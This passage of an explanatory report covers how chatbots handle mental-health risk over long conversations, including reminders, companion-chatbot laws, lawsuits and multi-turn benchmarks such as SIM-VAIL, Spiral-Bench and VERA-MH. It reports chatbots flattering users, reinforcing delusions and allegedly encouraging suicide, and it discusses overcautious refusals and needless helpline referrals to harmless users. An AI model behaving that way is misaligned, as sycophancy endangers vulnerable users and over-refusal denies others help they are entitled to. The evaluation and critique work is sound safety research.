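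The content and timing of reminders may matter more than their frequency. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared reminders that help a model stay in character in simulated conversations. On one scale, scores fell by about five points in the stretches without a reminder and changed by less than one point in the stretches with one. Part of that difference comes from an early decline before the first reminder. Using five reminders instead of three barely changed the overall decline, but instructions that addressed the model's specific behaviour worked better than either fixed schedule. This is consistent with the experiment by Shimgekar and colleagues, in which GPT-5 responded more carefully once it received a running score of the user's language. Their method requires neither retraining nor access to the model's activations, so a company could add it to an existing chatbot.

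### What interventions do to the people they interrupt

A reminder meant for the model can lead it to say things that users take as accusations. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude mention a long-conversation reminder, which the software adds to help Claude follow its instructions in long chats. In 2025 some users complained on forums that Claude questioned their mental health during ordinary work. The complaints don't show how often this happened, but the cause is easy to see. A reminder that depends only on length is added to every long chat, including those of novelists and programmers, few of whom are losing touch with reality.

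Even when a correction is appropriate, it is hard to word. OpenAI published an example of what it considers a good reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says it can see the user is frightened, tells them plainly that no outside force can take or insert thoughts, offers breathing exercises, suggests contacting a friend or a doctor, and invites them to keep talking. A clinician might object to contradicting the user so directly, which often fails with a settled delusion, or to inviting them to continue the conversation. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

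OpenAI may have underestimated how much switching models can upset users. Many were attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested until the company restored it for paying customers. A month later, Turley explained the router, which switches models when a user is upset, in response to what he called strong reactions. Someone who tells GPT-4o about a bereavement may therefore get a reply from a different model when they most want the familiar one, and grieve for that as well.

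Character.AI's safety changes made its characters less compelling, and users have been moving to other services, according to reporting summarised by Straight Arrow News. Some of these services are small, with fewer protections and more flattering chatbots. If the most attached users are the most likely to leave, a company's safety figures could improve while the people it was most worried about are worse off.

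An entire chatbot service may disappear. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the service is still running and that users can export their data. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale. Someone who has confided in a character for two years could lose the character and have their transcripts passed to a buyer they don't know.

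### What the law requires over time

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot isn't human, and suggest a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

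New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts. It also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, given at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and then every three hours. Unlike California's timed notice, New York's covers adults too, but it doesn't have to suggest a break. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

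Both laws define these products by features that matter over months, such as a continuing relationship or a memory of earlier chats, but a single message or a set amount of time triggers the duties they impose. If Brooks's 300 hours had counted as companion use in New York, he would have received up to 100 three-hourly notices that ChatGPT wasn't human, which he already knew. As an adult in California, he would have received no timed notices. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night for a year might never reach the three-hour mark. Fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News's summary of OpenAI's first report on teen use. Reaching those few is probably worthwhile, but the notice stays the same however many days they keep using the chatbot.

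The duty to refer suicidal users is more useful, but a chatbot can meet it while making things worse in other ways. California's annual count of referrals has the same weakness, since a rise could mean better detection, more distress or more ADHD questions answered with a helpline number.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, grew out of a December 2025 draft that came closer to regulating how a user's interactions develop over time. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. A human had to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The draft also included a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A duty to assess dependence addresses accumulated harm much more directly than such a reminder does. But it also obliges companies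 to keep psychological records, with the errors and privacy risks described in an earlier section, and the Chinese state can demand access to them.

### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that months of conversation with one of the company's characters had led to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, without deciding whether the claims were true. The parties settled in January 2026. At about the same time, Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several other families' suits. The settlements leave open whether the chatbots caused the harm. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued the company, and CBS News describes their claims as allegations.

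In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never stopped the conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be correct. Each referral would pass a safety check on a single reply, but the dispute is about the effect of ChatGPT's other messages.

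Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of seven cases filed together in California. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release from an online-safety firm, reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT has harmed children and misled their parents. In response, OpenAI pointed to its teen safeguards, including the parental alerts that it and Common Sense Media disagree about.

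## Testing whole conversations

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT by having people pose as teenagers, sometimes for hours at a time. Human testers use the same app customers do and can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. But the work is slow, and no two testers write the same messages, so it is hard to compare chatbots or to repeat the test after every update.

A fixed script is easier to repeat because every chatbot gets the same messages in the same order, as in the depression test described earlier. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes 16 structured scenarios, each 12 turns long, in which a delusion gradually develops. But a script doesn't adapt to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot persuades the user on turn four to sleep before deciding anything, the message on turn five may still announce a decision. Replaying a real conversation has the same limitation.

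Several recent tests use a language model to simulate the user. The model is given a profile, such as a man in a manic episode, and an aim, such as getting approval to bet his savings. It writes each new message after reading the chatbot's last reply. Afterwards, an LLM judge scores each turn, the whole conversation or both. A developer can run hundreds of these conversations before releasing a model, but the results are unreliable if the simulated user is unrealistic or the judge scores inaccurately.

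### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Their test, SIM-VAIL, is named after "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which supportive replies strengthen whatever is keeping the user unwell. For example, someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) feels better each time the chatbot promises that nothing bad will happen, but soon needs to ask again.

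The test has 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The aims are to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a companion, agree that symptoms are nothing serious, or treat suffering as admirable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user and had three conversations of up to ten turns per profile with each chatbot, 810 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the single turns, from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

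Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The effect of the user's aim depended on the vulnerability. Users with OCD usually got fairly safe replies, except when they wanted a companion or help with a risky plan, which for them meant making their rituals more efficient. With mania and psychosis, the harms tended to be stigma and danger to other people, while with the other three vulnerabilities they tended to be dependence, avoidance and repeated reassurance.

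As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims. The chatbots scored significantly lower with them, so the judge wasn't penalising every chatbot that went along with a leading question. The chatbots may still have treated healthy users the same way as the others. There is usually less wrong with a healthy person's belief, so agreeing with it does less harm.

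Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that it was still the safest, but GPT-5's 3.02 came from the original user and judge. A fair comparison would require testing the other chatbots with the new user and judge too.

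### Concern rises over ten turns

Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four groups, by whether the scores stayed low, rose gradually, rose after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the increase can't come from earlier exchanges influencing its scores. It could partly come from the simulated user, which tried to elicit a failure throughout and may have pressed harder later.

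The rise in scores could also come from how conversations ended. The simulated user stopped once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so a conversation with a failure would usually end on a high score. Even if scores varied at random, stopping at a bad reply would make them appear to rise. To check this, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group. The stopping rule therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, though it may have made it look steeper.

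The reported statistics imply about 8,100 turn scores, or ten per conversation, but the original conversations had only 6,329 turns. The extra scores may come from the continued conversations, which would be reasonable. But if Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in the missing turns by repeating each conversation's last score, as they did when sorting the groups, a failure that ended a conversation on turn four would count seven times.

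### Changing one reply

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a single reply affects what comes later. They found the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 and made two versions of the conversation up to that point. One kept the original reply, and the other replaced it with a rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was meant to be calmer and safer. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued each version for five turns. The user could react to the change, unlike in Lu and colleagues' test of activation capping.

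After the safer reply, the chatbot's later replies scored 0.41 points lower on average. The paper lists 482 conversations for this experiment in a caption but 518 in its methods section. The comparison is good evidence that the safer reply caused the drop, at least in simulation, because the two versions differed only in that reply and what followed from it. But 0.41 points is a small improvement in conversations that had already reached 7 out of 10. The gap didn't shrink significantly over the five turns, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the gap could have nearly closed by the end.

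Rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply affected that reply about four times as much as a safer reply affected the next one, relative to the variation between conversations. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model responds mainly to the latest message. An operator can't rewrite what users say, so it would probably have to correct several replies to make a conversation safe again.

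### Do clinicians agree with the judge?

To check the judge, 27 doctors in the UK and the US rated a sample of 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

That is a fair reading, but it sets a low standard. If the doctors' errors are independent, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with a single doctor. The LLM judge reached roughly three-quarters of that maximum. Both correlations would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, because the sample included similar numbers of exchanges at every score from 1 to 10. All the raters were doctors, but none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist,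 also rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely, but he had helped design the test.

The doctors rated 80% of the exchanges with simulated users as broadly plausible or better, but they saw only one user message and one reply at a time. A message can be believable on its own even if no real person would have written it after the previous seven. The ratings also don't show whether a real person would react to a reply as the simulated user did, and a test of whole conversations depends on those reactions being realistic.

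Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed the simulated users to plan messages that were likely to produce a safety failure. This is appropriate for a stress test, and it can show that such failures are possible. The researchers describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning a minimum level of risk, but the failure rate from a stress test can't set a minimum for how often failures happen in ordinary conversations.

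Ten turns is also too short to reveal some of the problems described earlier, such as those involving stored memories and a gradual loss of friends, which take weeks to develop. A low score over ten turns is encouraging about the start of a conversation, but it is little evidence of how the chatbot will behave weeks later.

Matthew Nour, who supervised the project, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock, and Weilnhammer is a paid consultant for the company. Microsoft AI funded the doctors' ratings, and a grant from the UK AI Security Institute paid for the simulations. Microsoft's Copilot assistant competes with the nine chatbots tested but wasn't among them. Weilnhammer and colleagues declare these interests in the paper and have published the conversations, scores and code, so other researchers can check the results.

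### Spiral-Bench and the app that people use

SIM-VAIL accessed the chatbots through their APIs, which let other software use a company's model, often without the instructions, memory and safety features of the consumer app. A second benchmark, Spiral-Bench, shows how much the difference between API and app can matter.

The AI researcher Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench, which focuses on delusion and sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it has 30 conversations of 20 turns each. An open model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker" who is easily influenced. In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, The Decoder reports. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its high score may be slightly generous, since models in SIM-VAIL's checks rated their own replies 0.9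 points less concerning than other judges did.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT website. For the website tests, research assistants copied every message over by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every reply.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than through the API, so researchers can't assume that the app is always safer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its consumer app than through the API without them.

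The results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour when tested through the API. By October, under the same model name, that ratio had roughly reversed. Each comparison rests on only 14 conversations, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety scores therefore need to include the test date, and an operator would have to repeat the test after each update.

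Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most often on turn 4 and less often afterwards. GPT-5 seldom did so at first, but did so more often as the conversation went on, which is better if the user is getting worse. Their study also shows how unrealistic a simulated user can be. One agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while apparently still typing to ChatGPT.

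### VERA-MH

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) test only how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They wrote 100 user profiles, 30 each at high, medium and low risk and ten at no risk, and recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each. Their first simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The current ones write less and can leave when they no longer expect anything useful. Many do, apparently frustrated. This is useful to know because a chatbot may drive a suicidal person away even if all its replies look safe.

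The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about five aspects of the conversation:

- whether the chatbot notices possible risk
- whether it asks about that risk
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether it is supportive
- whether it respects the limits of an AI

The questions for each aspect start with the most serious failures, and the first failure the judge finds decides the rating. Several good replies therefore can't make up for a harmful one.

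In VERA-MH, chance-corrected agreement was at least 0.77 between the judge and clinicians, and 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. This is much better than in SIM-VAIL, although the tasks were very different. VERA-MH's clinicians had practised together and answered narrow questions about whole conversations, while SIM-VAIL's doctors rated a single exchange from 1 to 10. Narrow questions seem worth using, even though they can miss failures that nobody thought to ask about.

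The simulated users are less dependable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians checked whether VERA-MH's users behaved as instructed. The users usually showed the level of suicide risk they were assigned, but they disclosed it exactly as openly as instructed in only a minority of cases. Most of the mismatches were by one category. Someone who hides their condition, as Brooks did with his brother, is especially hard for a chatbot to help, so the test is too easy if users who should be guarded speak openly.

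Belli and colleagues estimate that one evaluation costs about $220, so even a small company could afford it. They all work at Spring Health, a mental-health company, but they didn't release the test alongside a product, and the code is public. The 100 profiles are public too, so a developer could train a model to do well on them. The test is in English and mainly reflects the US population.

### The newest models

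All the chatbots in SIM-VAIL date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the main VERA-MH results are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Much of the evidence on models from late 2026 comes from the companies that make them.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the difficult conversations about self-harm and violence mentioned earlier, both with and without safety signals from other conversations. Astra improved on every set. With users under 18, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas tested, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The largest gains were in conversations about eating disorders and about age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

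OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, but this selection can also make a new model look better by comparison. If two models each fail in 10% of cases, and their failures are unrelated, a test made only of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally safe. The effect on OpenAI's comparison may be much less extreme, but gains on such a test are likely to overstate the general improvement. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's scores on a separate health test 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

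Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy test, described earlier, offers some independent evidence about Astra, but its five-reply conversations are too short to confirm OpenAI's results.

Anthropic has tested its 2025 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm that run over several turns. It reports appropriate responses in 86% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 behaves in line with Opus 4.8 over several turns, but that its replies are sometimes too long and detailed in conversations about reducing harm. Neither result covers Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026 and may behave differently.

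The companies can't be ranked by these percentages, because each wrote its own test conversations and decided what counted as a good reply. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's figure of 91% for GPT-5's replies about self-harm and suicide in October 2025, up from 77% for the previous version. That is higher than Anthropic's 86%, but a fair comparison would require an outside group to run the same test on both.

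### Choosing what to measure

A good simulation can still mislead if the tester only averages the scores. Suppose three chatbots each have a ten-turn conversation with the same user. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a failure.

| Chatbot | Scores by turn | Average | Worst score | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1.8 | 9 | Turn 10 |
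| B | 2, 2, 7, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 7 | Turn 3 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | None |

Chatbot A has the best average, but its last reply is the most dangerous of all 30, and no later reply corrects it. A nine-turn test would have given Chatbot A a perfect score. Averages can still be useful. In SIM-VAIL, the average over turns had a correlation of 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. But an average is least reliable for a chatbot whose failures are rare, severe and late in the conversation.

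The time to the first failure shows how long a user can talk before something goes wrong, but it needs careful handling when some conversations never fail. In one analysis, Weilnhammer and colleagues averaged the number of turns before the score reached 5, entering 10 for conversations in which it never did. A chatbot that failed on turn 10 and one that would have stayed safe for a hundred turns therefore got the same number. The Kaplan–Meier estimator described earlier avoids this by counting a conversation only for as long as it lasted.

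Time to failure alone would still rank A above B, although B corrected itself at once. To measure recovery, testers have to continue the conversation after a failure. Anthropic tests whether Claude can change course after things have gone wrong, using real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users had shared as feedback. Unlike simulations, these contain users' actual words, but they come only from people who chose to send feedback, and those people can't react to the new reply.

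A tester should also report the result for the worst-affected kind of user. If a chatbot scores 1.5 with 29 of SIM-VAIL's profiles and 9 with the last, its average is only 1.75. Finding that profile takes more than the three conversations per profile that SIM-VAIL uses. If a chatbot fails in one in five conversations with a certain kind of user, three conversations will miss the problem about half the time. The worst of 30 results will look bad partly by chance, so the tester should retest that profile with new conversations before drawing conclusions.

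All these measures would favour a chatbot that refused to discuss anything personal. To detect such a chatbot, a test needs some users who are upset but not in danger, and others who mention a worrying subject for an ordinary reason, such as a student writing an essay on suicide prevention. VERA-MH's standard marks a chatbot down for raising suicide risk when the context is clearly harmless, and OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. A tester could count how many of these users get a refusal or an unneeded helpline number, and how many then leave.
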